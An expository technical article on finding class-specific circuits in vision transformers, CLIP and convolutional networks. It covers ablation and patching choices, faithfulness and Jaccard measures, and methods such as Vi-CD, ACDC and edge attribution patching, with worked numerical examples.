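# Class-specific circuits in CLIP and ViT image models

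## How image models choose a class, and what a circuit is

A class circuit is a small part of an image-recognition model that is enough to reproduce the model's recognition of one class, such as "zebra". Finding these circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain trained neural networks by the computations inside them. An image model has tens or hundreds of millions of learned numbers, and nearly all of them are used to process every picture. If a small part of the model is enough to recognize zebras, researchers have far less to examine. They can also compare that part with the one for "horse", or with the part that does the same job in another model.

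Most of the models are vision transformers (ViTs). Some were trained on photographs with class labels, and others, the CLIP models, were trained on photographs with captions. It is hard to tell whether the two kinds of training produce different circuits, because the answer depends on how each model picks a class and how the researcher isolates the circuit.

### The vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, originally an architecture for text, to images by treating small square patches as if they were words. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives 196 patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, which has 768 numbers in the ViT-Base model size, and the model adds a second learned vector to it that encodes the patch's position. The sequence also includes a class token, or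 CLS token, a learned vector that corresponds to no part of the image. Its final state serves as the model's summary of the whole image.

These 197 vectors, or tokens, then pass through a stack of layers. ViT-Base has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over all the tokens, which sum to one, and returns the weighted sum of their linearly transformed vectors. The MLP block works on each token separately. It expands the vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to 768. LayerNorm shifts and rescales each vector before the attention heads and again before the MLP block, so that its entries have a standard mean and spread.

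Heads and MLP blocks do not overwrite the vectors they receive. They add to them. If $z_{\ell-1}$ stands for the tokens on entry to layer $\ell$, MSA for the combined output of that layer's heads and LN for LayerNorm, then

$$z'_\ell = z_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{MSA}_\ell(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})), \qquad z_\ell = z'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)).$$

Written out over all $L$ layers, with $a_{\ell,h}$ for the output of head $h$ and $m_\ell$ for that of the MLP block, the final state is one long sum:

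$$z_L = z_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_h a_{\ell,h} + m_\ell\Big).$$

This running sum is the residual stream. A head in layer 11 receives the outputs of layer 2 directly, as terms in the sum, as well as indirectly, through their effects on layers 3 to 10. This is why researchers can describe two components many layers apart as connected.

### Two ways to read out a class

A supervised model, meaning one trained on class labels, ends in a classification head. In its simplest form this is a single linear layer that multiplies the final CLS vector $y$ by one learned weight vector per class:

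$$s_c = w_c \cdot y + b_c.$$

The number $s_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and the model predicts the class with the largest logit. Labels usually come from ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, so the head produces 1,000 logits. Experiments that would take too long on the full dataset can use Imagenette, a subset of ten classes chosen because models separate them easily: tench (a fish), English springer (a dog), cassette player, chain saw, church, French horn, garbage truck, gas pump, golf ball and parachute. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) uses these ten classes to study how circuits vary. Because the classes are so different, they reveal little about whether related classes share components. The same researchers also extracted circuits for zebra, tabby cat and several dog breeds.

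CLIP has no fixed list of classes. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million pairs of images and texts. Each training step took 32,768 pairs. The objective raised the similarity between the embeddings (the output vectors) of each image and its own text, and lowered it for all the mismatched combinations. Models with this kind of objective are contrastive models. To classify a picture, a user writes a sentence for each class, for instance "A photo of a zebra.", and compares its embedding $u_c$ with the image embedding $v$, which in the ViT versions is a linear projection of the final CLS vector:

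$$s_c = e^{t}\,\frac{v \cdot u_c}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert u_c\rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and lies between −1 and 1. The factor $e^{t}$ is a scale that the model learns in training, with a maximum of 100. Suppose the cosine is 0.30 for "zebra" and 0.25 for "horse", and there are no other classes. With a scale of 100, the logits differ by 5 and the model gives zebra a probability of 99.3%. Without the scale, they differ by 0.05 and the probability is 51.2%. The model chooses zebra in both cases, but the scale makes logit differences 100 times larger, which affects any method that removes parts of a model according to how far a logit moves. Żukowska and colleagues describe the logits of their CLIP model simply as dot products between image and text embeddings, and logits from a classification head have no such bound. A cut-off in logit units therefore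 cannot carry over from one model to the other.

Radford and colleagues point out that CLIP's readout is also a linear classifier, with weights supplied by the text encoder. The classifier therefore depends on how the text is worded. Putting the class name into the sentence "A photo of a {label}." instead of using the name alone raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different sentences added another 3.5. A "zebra" circuit in CLIP is therefore a circuit for matching the image to one particular text vector.

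Many of the experiments use OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, trained OpenCLIP models on up to two billion public image-text pairs and found that they improve with scale differently from OpenAI's originals, despite identical architectures. They attribute the difference largely to the training data. A CLIP model and a supervised ViT also differ in both training data and objective, so either may contribute to differences between them.

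### Circuits of nodes and circuits of edges

Researchers looking for a circuit first represent the model as a graph. The nodes are its components, and an edge runs from one component to a later one that receives its output through the residual stream. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that researchers can choose the level of detail, so a node may be a whole MLP block or a single neuron. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods in language models, define a circuit as a set of nodes and edges in this graph. Most studies select only nodes or only edges. Żukowska and colleagues select edges, while Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, selects nodes, most of them single dimensions of an activation vector.

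A network of four components shows why the two can disagree. Let A and B be attention heads, C an MLP block and D the readout that computes the zebra logit. For one image, A outputs 2 and B outputs 1. C's output is twice A's and doesn't depend on B. D adds the outputs of A, B and C. For simplicity, anything removed counts as zero.

| What stays intact | Contributions that reach D | Zebra logit |
|---|---|---|
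| The whole network | 4 (A→C→D), 2 (A→D), 1 (B→D) | 7 |
| Nodes A, C and D | 4 (A→C→D), 2 (A→D) | 6 |
| Edges A→C and C→D | 4 (A→C→D) | 4 |

Both circuits involve the same three components. The node circuit keeps every connection between them, while the edge circuit omits the direct one from A to D and loses 2 points of logit. Only an edge circuit can show that C needs A's output and D does not. Finding an edge circuit takes a larger search, because the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes.

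The distinction also affects scoring. The MIB benchmark counts a node as equivalent to all its outgoing edges (*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, 2025). If a researcher finds the edge circuit above but tests it by keeping every outgoing edge of A and C, the measured logit is 6, although the circuit's own edges produce 4. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in five language models on a copying task and found that the looser test inflated circuit accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

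### What takes the place of a removed part

Deleting a component from a residual network means replacing its output with another value, and the zero used in the toy example is only one option. Suppose a head adds 7 to the zebra logit on a photograph of a zebra, 5 on average over all photographs, and 4.5 on the first photograph with the zebra painted out.

Zero ablation replaces the head's contribution of 7 with 0, so the logit falls by 7. Most of that drop is unrelated to zebras, because the head contributes about 5 for any picture. Mean ablation substitutes the head's average contribution and lowers the logit by 2. Activation patching substitutes the head's value from a run on a second input, which here lowers the logit by 2.5. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, prefer the last two methods because they erase what varies between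 inputs and preserve what is constant, and because zeros can push a network into states it never reaches in normal use. But in two tiny transformers built to run a known program, Conmy and colleagues recovered the true circuit perfectly with zero ablation and did poorly with patching.

For a circuit made of edges, patching applies to each connection separately. If $r_u(x)$ is the output of component $u$ on the original image and $r_u(\tilde{x})$ its output on the altered one, then a later component $v$ receives

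$$\sum_{u}\big(i_{uv}\,r_u(x) + (1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde{x})\big),$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. The altered image decides what the method can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. With a painted-out zebra on an unchanged savannah, an edge that carries only information about grassland transmits the same thing in both runs, and the search can discard it even if the model normally uses grassland as a clue.

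The effect of an ablation depends on which connections it cuts. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) took the direct contributions of all MLP blocks to the final image embedding in OpenCLIP models and replaced them with their averages over ImageNet images. Accuracy in a ViT-B/16 fell only from 70.22% to 67.04%, and two larger models lost less than two percentage points. The intervention cut the edges from MLP blocks to the output, but every later head still received the MLP outputs intact. Ablating the blocks as nodes would have cut those connections too, so the small drop doesn't show that the models can do without their MLP blocks. Any ablation can also change the scale of the residual stream, which LayerNorm then readjusts, giving the remaining components more weight than they had in the full model.

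Researchers call removing parts of a model "pruning". Engineers already used the word for compressing a model by deleting weights or whole heads to save memory or time. The compressed model should still handle every class, whereas circuit extraction keeps only one function. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, used pruning in this second sense to isolate the subnetwork that computes a single internal feature of an image model. A circuit saves no computing time, because it still runs inside the full model, with substitute values replacing everything outside the circuit. The edge-pruning method of Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, even needs extra memory, because each component must receive its own mixture of original and substitute inputs. Zhang does both kinds of pruning in one study,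 first deleting 70% or 90% of a supervised ViT's weights and then looking for class circuits in what remains.

### Sufficient, necessary, or only one of several

A circuit is sufficient for a class if the model still recognises the class when the circuit alone stays intact. It is necessary if recognition fails when the circuit alone is ablated. The usual measure of success in the first test is faithfulness, but the term covers several formulas. Żukowska and colleagues use classification accuracy. Mueller and colleagues use

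$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is a difference between two logits, measured for the circuit $C$, the full network $N$ and the network with everything ablated, $\varnothing$. A value of 1 means that the circuit recovers the full difference, and 0 that it recovers none.

Passing the first test doesn't show whether a circuit will pass the second. Suppose two heads, P and Q, each output 4 on a picture of a zebra and 0 on the same picture with the zebra removed. An MLP block, G, adds their outputs and caps the sum at 4 to give the zebra logit. The logit for "horse" is always 1.

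- With everything intact, zebra beats horse by 4 to 1, a difference of 3.
- With only P and G intact, G outputs 4 and the difference is still 3.
- With P ablated and the rest intact, Q supplies the 4 and the difference is again 3.
- With everything ablated, zebra scores 0 and loses by 1.

The circuit of P and G has a faithfulness of (3 + 1)/(3 + 1) = 1, so it is fully sufficient, but P is not necessary at all. The reverse also occurs. If G responded only when P and Q were both active, each head would be necessary but neither would be sufficient alone.

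Real transformers contain arrangements of this kind. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads in language models, which contribute little until another head is ablated and then take over part of its work. In one study they compensated for about 70% of the loss. Redundancy makes the result of a search partly arbitrary. A method that tests connections one at a time can remove either the edge from P to G or the edge from Q to G without hurting performance, but not both, so it keeps whichever it tests second.

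The standard measure of agreement between two such results is the Jaccard similarity, the size of their intersection divided by the size of their union:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The two searches return the edges {Q→G, G→logit} and {P→G, G→logit}. They share one edge out of three, so $J$ is 1/3, although the model and the class are the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues found something similar in language models. For one copying task, they extracted 15 circuits from each of five models: three from each of four sets of prompts that differed in how common their words were, and three from a mixed set. Within a model, circuits from different sets differed in their edges but worked about equally well on one another's prompts. When they trained small networks that used two separate mechanisms, the same tests detected the difference. A low Jaccard similarity alone is therefore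 weak evidence that two circuits compute different things.

A high similarity can also be misleading, because large circuits overlap by chance. If two circuits each keep a random fraction $p$ of the same set of edges, their expected similarity is about $p/(2-p)$, which is roughly 0.05 when each keeps a tenth of the edges and 0.33 when each keeps half.

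## Category circuits in convolutional networks

The first automated searches for circuits in image models used convolutional networks, the standard architecture for images before the vision transformer. Hamblin and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit behind a single internal feature. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, started from a small set of example images. Both methods are now mainly of historical interest, but later work used the same basic procedure of scoring the parts of a network, keeping the best-scoring ones and testing what they can do. Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, used it to extract one circuit for each of the 1,000 ImageNet categories.

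A convolutional network turns an image into stacks of two-dimensional activation maps. Each layer has a set of filters, and each filter produces one map. For every map $A_i$ that it receives, filter $j$ has a small grid of weights $w_{ji}$, called a kernel. It slides each kernel across the corresponding map, adds up the results and adds a constant, the bias:

$$A_j = \sum_i w_{ji} * A_i + b_j.$$

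A kernel therefore connects one filter to another and acts as an edge. Most of these experiments use AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. In a fully connected layer, each unit has a separate weight for every unit in the previous layer. The last layer has one unit per class, and that unit's activation is the class's logit.

### Preserving the responses of one filter

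Hamblin and colleagues chose a filter deep in a network and asked which of the earlier kernels it needs. If $f(\theta; x)$ is the filter's response to image $x$ with all the weights $\theta$ in place, they wanted pruned weights $\bar\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \big| f(\theta; x_i) - f(\bar\theta; x_i) \big|$$

while keeping no more than a set number of kernels. Every kernel had to retain its original weights or become zero. Pruning for compression normally includes retraining, which can build a mechanism that the original network didn't have. The condition ruled this out, so that any circuit they found was "latent within the network as is".

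There are far too many combinations of kernels to test, so the method gives each kernel a saliency score, an estimate of how much the filter's response would change without it. Hamblin and colleagues compared four scores:

- ActGrad multiplies each activation $a$ in the kernel's output map by the gradient $\partial f/\partial a$ and averages the absolute values, $|a\,\partial f/\partial a|$, over the map.
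- SNIP does the same with the kernel's weights, averaging $|w\,\partial f/\partial w|$.
- FORCE computes SNIP, removes some kernels and computes it again, over ten rounds.
- The magnitude score, included as a baseline, is the average of $|w|$ and ignores the gradient.

For instance, an activation of 3 with a gradient of 0.5 gets an ActGrad value of 1.5, because setting the activation to zero would change $f$ by that amount if $f$ were linear. ActGrad and SNIP measure a kernel's importance in the full network, while FORCE is meant to measure it in the pruned network, where the gradients are different.

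Hamblin and colleagues compared the scores on AlexNet, VGG11, Inception, ResNet18 and a second AlexNet with extra training that pushed many of its kernels towards zero. In each network, they took 60 random filters, scored the kernels on 2,000 ImageNet images and extracted circuits at 13 sizes, keeping between 99% and 0.1% of the kernels. They measured faithfulness as the absolute correlation between the filter's original responses and its responses in the circuit. The three gradient-based scores performed about equally well, though ActGrad was slightly better in places, and all three beat magnitude. Unlike magnitude, the gradient-based scores reflect that a large weight may matter a great deal to the network but very little to a particular filter.

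Filters varied widely in how much of the network was needed to preserve their responses. One filter in AlexNet's third layer has 12,864 kernels upstream of it, yet a circuit of 13 kernels gave responses highly correlated with the original ones. The filter responded mainly to a magenta dot slightly to the right of centre. In the specially trained AlexNet, every filter tested in the last three convolutional layers kept a correlation above 0.99 when half its kernels were removed. When only a fifth or less remained, the correlation stayed high for some filters and fell quickly for others.

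The scores also affect where in the network the circuit lies. When 10% of kernels were kept overall, circuits selected by raw ActGrad scores included almost every kernel in the first layer of the specially trained AlexNet. After Hamblin and colleagues rescaled the scores within each layer to run from 0 to 1, the circuits included only 35–60% of the first-layer kernels. Rescaling improved the correlation for some filters and reduced it for others, so it is unclear which division between layers is right.

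A filter also does not necessarily correspond to a class. One filter in the fifth layer responded both to the faces of terriers and to metal cylinders. When Hamblin and colleagues scored kernels on the terrier images alone, the resulting circuit preserved the response to terriers longer than the response to cylinders. Scoring on the cylinder images had the reverse effect. The two circuits used much the same first-layer kernels but diverged in later layers. As a control, they split the mixed images at random, and the two halves gave nearly the same circuit. The circuit for this filter therefore depends on the images used for scoring.

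### Tracing a concept from example images

Rajaram and colleagues made the images the starting point. Their user supplies pictures of something, such as cars, and the method looks for neurons in successive layers that depend on one another when the network processes those pictures. (A neuron here is a whole channel, the output of one filter.) For neuron $m$ in one layer and $n$ in the next, the cross-layer attribution score is

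$$\mathrm{attr}(m,n) = \underset{x}{\mathrm{mean}}\; |a_m(x)|\,\frac{\partial \lVert a_n(x)\rVert_2}{\partial a_m(x)}.$$

The first factor is large if $m$ is active on the pictures, and the second is large if a small increase in $m$ would strengthen $n$. Unlike ActGrad, the formula does not take the absolute value of the gradient, so a neuron that suppresses the next one gets a negative score and is unlikely to be selected.

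The method keeps $k$ neurons per layer. It begins with the $k$ neurons in the first chosen layer that have the highest total attribution to the next layer. In each later layer, it selects the $k$ neurons that depend most on those already selected. It then sweeps backward and forward through the layers, reselecting neurons each time, until the selection stops changing.

Rajaram and colleagues tested their method on a circuit that human researchers had already found. By inspecting weights in the InceptionV1 network, Olah and colleagues had identified a car-detecting neuron that draws on three neurons in the previous layer, which detect wheels, windows and car bodies. Rajaram and colleagues ran their search with $k = 5$ on 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars. It recovered all four neurons and added others that also respond to cars. This is good evidence that the search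 finds what a careful person would find, but weaker evidence about the additional neurons, because the method must return five neurons per layer however many the concept needs. Rajaram and colleagues name this fixed width as their main limitation.

They also built a test in which they knew what the network had to recognise. Each picture in their CatFish dataset combines objects from two ImageNet classes, such as a tabby cat and pajamas, and is labelled with the pair. The dataset has 20 pairs, drawn from ten ImageNet classes. After fine-tuning InceptionV1 on these pictures, the researchers extracted a circuit for each single object and cut its connections between two layers. Without the sports-car circuit, the network no longer recognised the car in a picture of a sports car and a loafer, but it still recognised the loafer and spread its probability roughly equally over all the classes that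 include one. Circuits for whole pairs also overlapped heavily with the combined circuits of their two objects.

Rajaram and colleagues also applied the method to CLIP, but the circuit they extracted detects written words, which can mislead CLIP about what a picture shows. CLIP had to distinguish red traffic lights from green ones in pictures overlaid with the name of the opposite colour, and it was right on 3% of them. The researchers used 50 images to find the text circuit, then set its neurons to zero. This removed 6% of the edges in one layer and raised accuracy to 87%. CLIP's mistakes therefore depended on those neurons, but the rest of the model remained in place, so the experiment doesn't show that any small part of CLIP is sufficient to recognise a traffic light.

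When a set of example pictures contains several concepts, this method also merges them into one circuit. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) instead traces a separate circuit forward from each neuron that responds unusually strongly to a picture. It connects two neurons if silencing the first weakens the second and if the two respond most strongly to many of the same images. One picture of a scoreboard produced 17 circuits, including one for sky, one for flags and one for a clock. Across four convolutional networks, ablating the neurons in such circuits lowered the logit by 8.6 on average, compared with 2.4 for the same number of random neurons. The finer division produced more readable circuits but did not rank the connections better. When Kwon and colleagues removed or restored edges in a ResNet-50 in order of importance, the older method's ranking had a slightly steeper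 effect than theirs.

### One circuit for each ImageNet class

Andrade and Konkle applied the approach of Hamblin and colleagues to an output unit of AlexNet instead of an internal filter. For each class, they scored every weight by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output unit and averaging over images. Four images per class were enough for a stable ranking. They then set weights to zero, starting with the lowest scores.

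In the substitution test, the pruned network computes the logit for one class, such as zebra, and the intact network computes the other 999. The class with the largest logit is the prediction. Circuit substitution accuracy is the fraction of zebra pictures that this combination labels as zebra, minus the fraction of other pictures that it labels as zebra. This is a narrower test than restricting a whole model to one circuit, because the intact network still computes the logits for the other classes.

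The search uses 20 images from each category and proceeds as follows:

1. Remove a growing share of the weights in the fully connected layers.
2. At each step, choose a new bias for the output unit, the one that gives the highest substitution accuracy.
3. Stop when accuracy falls below a chosen level.
4. Repeat the procedure for the convolutional layers.

On 30 new images per category, the circuits averaged 47.5% accuracy, about 91% of the unpruned AlexNet's 52.3%. Andrade and Konkle report an average "sparsity" of 45.3%, with a standard deviation of 16.2 percentage points, but do not define the term. Hamblin and colleagues used it for the share of the network kept, but Andrade and Konkle describe pruning as a sweep over increasing sparsity, which suggests they mean the share removed. The average circuit therefore keeps about half the network, either 45.3% or 54.7%.

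The stopping rule fixes how much accuracy a circuit may lose and lets its size vary by class. Żukowska and colleagues later pursued the same aim in transformers by setting a separate pruning threshold for each class, so that each circuit kept over 80% of the model's performance. Both approaches let researchers compare the sizes of circuits that work about equally well, but the accuracy is then largely the researchers' choice. The 91% shows that the circuits also work on new pictures, though a stricter or looser rule would have changed that figure.

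The order in which layers are pruned also matters. Pruning the fully connected layers first uses up most of the permitted loss before the search reaches the convolutional layers. Searching in the opposite order could produce a different circuit with similar accuracy.

Other versions of the method produced much smaller circuits from the same network. In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025), circuits needed a median of only 5.0% of the connections to reach 85% of the unpruned accuracy. *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits* (Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez, 2026) divided the pruning between layers according to how much each further cut increased the loss. The resulting circuits kept 6% of the network and were 2% more accurate than the full network. Since the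 network was the same and accuracy was similar, the tenfold difference in circuit size must come largely from the extraction method.

The 2026 circuits were also very uneven across layers, keeping about 93% of the weights in the first layer and 5.2% in the sixth, which is the first fully connected layer. They were still small overall because AlexNet's fully connected layers hold roughly 95% of its weights. In the sixth layer, the median connection belonged to only 3 of the 1,000 circuits, but if each circuit keeps 5.2% of the connections, the average connection must belong to 52. A minority of connections must therefore belong to a great many circuits.

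### What the refitted bias changes

Andrade and Konkle refit the bias because setting weights to zero, like other forms of zero ablation, can shift the output unit's activation up or down on every image. Suppose that AlexNet's zebra unit outputs 12 on a photograph of a zebra and 6 on one of a horse, and that its strongest rival outputs 10 on both. The network labels only the first picture as zebra. If the pruned circuit outputs 8 and 2, it separates the pictures as well as before, but neither is labeled as zebra. Adding 4 to the bias restores the original outputs and labels. Hamblin and colleagues did not need this correction because they used a correlation, which does not change when a constant is added to all the responses.

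Adjusting one bias per class cannot create the ability to tell zebras from horses. If the circuit output 8 for both a zebra photograph and a horse photograph, any bias would label both as zebra or neither. The ranking of pictures from least to most zebra-like therefore comes from AlexNet's own weights, but the researchers chose the point at which "zebra" beats the other classes after pruning, to maximise the score. The results support the claim that AlexNet already contained a small subnetwork that distinguishes the class, but they don't establish that this subnetwork already made the decision without the adjustment. Testing the same circuits with their original biases would show how much the adjustment contributes, but Andrade and Konkle do not report this test.

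The accuracy measure makes the choice of bias more important. With 20 pictures from each of 1,000 categories, there are 20 zebras and 19,980 other images. Suppose a higher bias correctly labels 5 more zebras but also labels 200 other pictures as zebras. If false alarms are counted as a share of all non-zebra pictures, as is usual, the score gains 25 percentage points from the extra zebras and loses one from the false alarms, even though most pictures labelled "zebra" are now something else.

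A similar effect may explain the most surprising result for AlexNet. Andrade and colleagues found in 2025 that accuracy first rose as they removed connections, to a median peak of 188% of the unpruned level with 13.3% of the connections left. They suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle competition between classes. But a method that removes the connections with the lowest contributions first, and counts negative contributions as low, will start with those that inhibit the zebra unit. That unit then has the highest output more often, since the other 999 class units still have all their inhibition, and the extra mistakes lower the measured accuracy only slightly. The 2026 version prunes positive and negative connections separately to keep the two in balance, and its circuits exceeded the full network by only 2%.

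## Pruning connections one at a time in OpenCLIP and a supervised ViT

The AlexNet methods score each weight and then remove weights in order of their scores. In April 2026, Żukowska and colleagues introduced a slower method for vision transformers, called Vi-CD (Automatic Visual Circuit Discovery). It cuts one connection between two components, measures how much the class logit changes, and then either restores the connection or leaves it out before testing the next one. They applied it to a supervised ViT-B trained on ImageNet and to an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32. They report that Vi-CD's circuits are about a tenth the size of comparably accurate ones from a faster method, which estimates the effect of every connection at once.

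### A search procedure from language models

Vi-CD adapts ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy and colleagues developed in 2023 for language models. Researchers had been finding circuits by hand, patching one connection after another, and ACDC automated that work. It needs a graph of the model, a set of inputs that produce the behaviour, a matching set of inputs that do not, and a pruning threshold $\tau$. The procedure is as follows:

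1. Start with the full graph $G$ as the circuit $H$.
2. Visit the nodes in order from output to input, so that the search reaches a component only after everything that reads from it.
3. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time and replace what each edge carries with its value on the matching input.
4. If this makes the circuit's predictions differ from the full model's by less than $\tau$ more than before, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

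Conmy and colleagues measure the difference in predictions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $p_G(c)$ and $p_H(c)$ are the probabilities that the full model and the circuit give to answer $c$, then

$$D(G\,\|\,H) = \sum_c p_G(c)\,\log\frac{p_G(c)}{p_H(c)},$$

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. ACDC removes edge $e$ if $D(G\,\|\,H\setminus\{e\}) - D(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$. In one test, the language model GPT-2 Small had to complete a sentence about a war with an end year later than the start year. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

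ACDC tests each edge in the network that remains after earlier removals, so it can handle redundancy. When two heads can each supply the whole zebra signal, as P and Q did in the earlier example, ACDC keeps one of them. A method that scores each edge separately in the full network could discard both.

However, the result depends on the order of the tests. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that renumbering the attention heads within a layer, which makes no difference to the model, is enough to change the circuit ACDC finds, although the new circuit works about as well. Conmy and colleagues also found that results vary with the choice of metric and settings, and that ACDC tends to miss components that work against the correct answer.

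Vi-CD replaces the KL divergence with the change in the target logit, which is the logit of the class under study. It removes an edge if patching that edge changes the target logit by less than a threshold chosen for the class. (One sentence in the paper's appendix reverses this rule, which would keep the edges that matter least.) The two criteria can disagree because the KL divergence also depends on the other classes. Suppose that on a zebra photograph the zebra logit is 12 and the horse logit is 9. If patching an edge raises the horse logit to 13 but leaves the zebra logit at 12, Vi-CD removes the edge because the target logit has not changed, even though the model now predicts "horse".

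Small losses can also accumulate. If the search removes 1,800 edges and each removal lowers the logit by 0.05, the total loss is 90, far more than any realistic logit. Many of the changes will cancel out in practice, but the threshold limits only the effect of a single removal. Żukowska and colleagues therefore test the finished circuit separately by leaving only its edges intact and measuring how often the model still predicts the correct class.

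### Photographs with the object painted out

For each class, Żukowska and colleagues use 128 photographs that the full model classifies correctly. Each photograph is paired with a copy in which plausible background replaces the object. Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) originally made these copies in *ForAug* to train classifiers on objects pasted onto new backgrounds.

Their process starts with a segmentation model, which finds the object from a text prompt containing the class name and a broader category, such as "sorrel" and "horse". It proposes up to three outlines. For each one, an inpainting model erases the outlined region and fills it in. Six classifiers trained on ImageNet then help to choose the best version. If $\bar P_c$ is their average probability for the correct class $c$, a cut-out object $o$ and its background $b$ receive the score

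$$\log \bar P_c(o) + \log\big(1-\bar P_c(b)\big) + 2\log\Big(1-\Big|\tfrac{\text{size}(o)}{\text{size}(b)}-0.1\Big|\Big).$$

The score is high if the classifiers recognise the class in the cut-out but not in the background, and if the cut-out covers about a tenth of the picture. Nauen and colleagues also discard backgrounds that are at least 80% inpainted. The outlines are fairly accurate, with an average of 91% of their area inside ImageNet's bounding boxes for the objects. But the score only selects the best of at most three candidates, so the chosen background may still contain clues to the class.

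Vi-CD runs the model on the original photograph and applies the edge-patching formula given earlier, with the inpainted photograph as the altered image. All the heads in a layer share one input in its graph, so it applies the formula once to the whole layer's attention. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) point out in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* that an edge inside the circuit carries its sender's output in the current run. This can differ from the sender's output in the intact model, because patches earlier in the network may have changed the sender's input. If every edge into a head carries inpainted values, the head's output contains no information about the zebra, so keeping an edge that leaves that head has no effect.

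Żukowska and colleagues chose inpainted partners so that the search would discard edges that carry only background information. If the partner had been a photograph of a different scene, the search would also have kept those edges.

### Counting the connections

The shared input makes the search much shorter. The number of edges follows from the ViT-Base architecture, which has twelve layers with twelve heads and one MLP block each. The attention input of layer $\ell$ receives one edge from the embedded image and one from each of the 13 components in every earlier layer, or $1 + 13(\ell-1)$ edges. The MLP block also reads the twelve heads of its own layer, so it receives $13\ell$ edges. The output receives one edge from each of the 157 components, including the embedded image. The total is 2,041 edges.

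Many studies of language models use finer graphs, in which each head has its own input. Some also split that input into three, one each for the queries and keys that determine the head's attention weights and the values it passes on.

| Edges entering | One input per layer | One input per head | Three inputs per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 870 | 10,440 | 31,320 |
| MLP blocks | 1,014 | 1,014 | 1,014 |
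| Output | 157 | 157 | 157 |
| Total | 2,041 | 11,611 | 32,491 |

Two published figures support this count. GPT-2 Small also has twelve layers of twelve heads, and Hanna and colleagues report 32,491 edges for it. Counting one input per head, Bayat Makou and colleagues report 11,467 edges for Pythia-160m, a language model of the same shape. That is 144 fewer than in the table, because Pythia's MLP blocks run in parallel with the heads in their own layer and so don't receive those heads' outputs.

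Żukowska and colleagues estimate that the shared input reduces the number of edges by a factor of about the number of heads, which is 12. This is correct for the edges into attention, which fall from 10,440 to 870. But the number of edges into the MLP blocks and the output stays the same, so the total falls only by a factor of 5.7. Compared with the graph that has three inputs per head, the total is smaller by a factor of 15.9.

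The coarser, shared-input graph can show that layer 8 depends on the output of a certain head in layer 3, but not which of layer 8's twelve heads uses it. The percentage of edges kept also means something different in each graph. A circuit with 204 edges keeps 10% of the shared-input graph. In the graph with one input per head, those edges correspond to 2,448 edges (21%) if they all enter attention, but only 204 (1.8%) if none do. The percentages for Vi-CD are therefore not directly comparable with those from language models.

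Vi-CD must patch every edge at least once. With 128 photographs per class, finding one circuit requires running at least 261,000 images through the model. Żukowska and colleagues limit each search to 900 visited nodes. The graph has about 170 nodes, so a search can reach this limit only if it visits some nodes more than once.

### Estimating the effects from gradients

The main alternatives avoid patching each edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of patching from a gradient. For an edge from $u$ to $v$, the estimated change in a loss $L$ is

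$$(\tilde z_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v L(x),$$

where $z_u$ and $\tilde z_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and the altered image, and $\nabla_v L(x)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$ on the original image. The loss can simply be the target logit with its sign reversed. The first factor measures how much the signal on the edge would change, and the gradient measures how sensitive the result is to a small change there. Two forward passes and one backward pass provide everything needed to score all the edges. The researcher then keeps the $k$ edges with the largest absolute scores.

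The estimate is exact only if the loss changes linearly between the two values. For a small language model that completes documentation in computer code, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates correlated weakly with the true effects of patching (R² = 0.27). EAP still recovered circuits found by hand better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues recommended using EAP to remove most of the edges and ACDC to search the rest.

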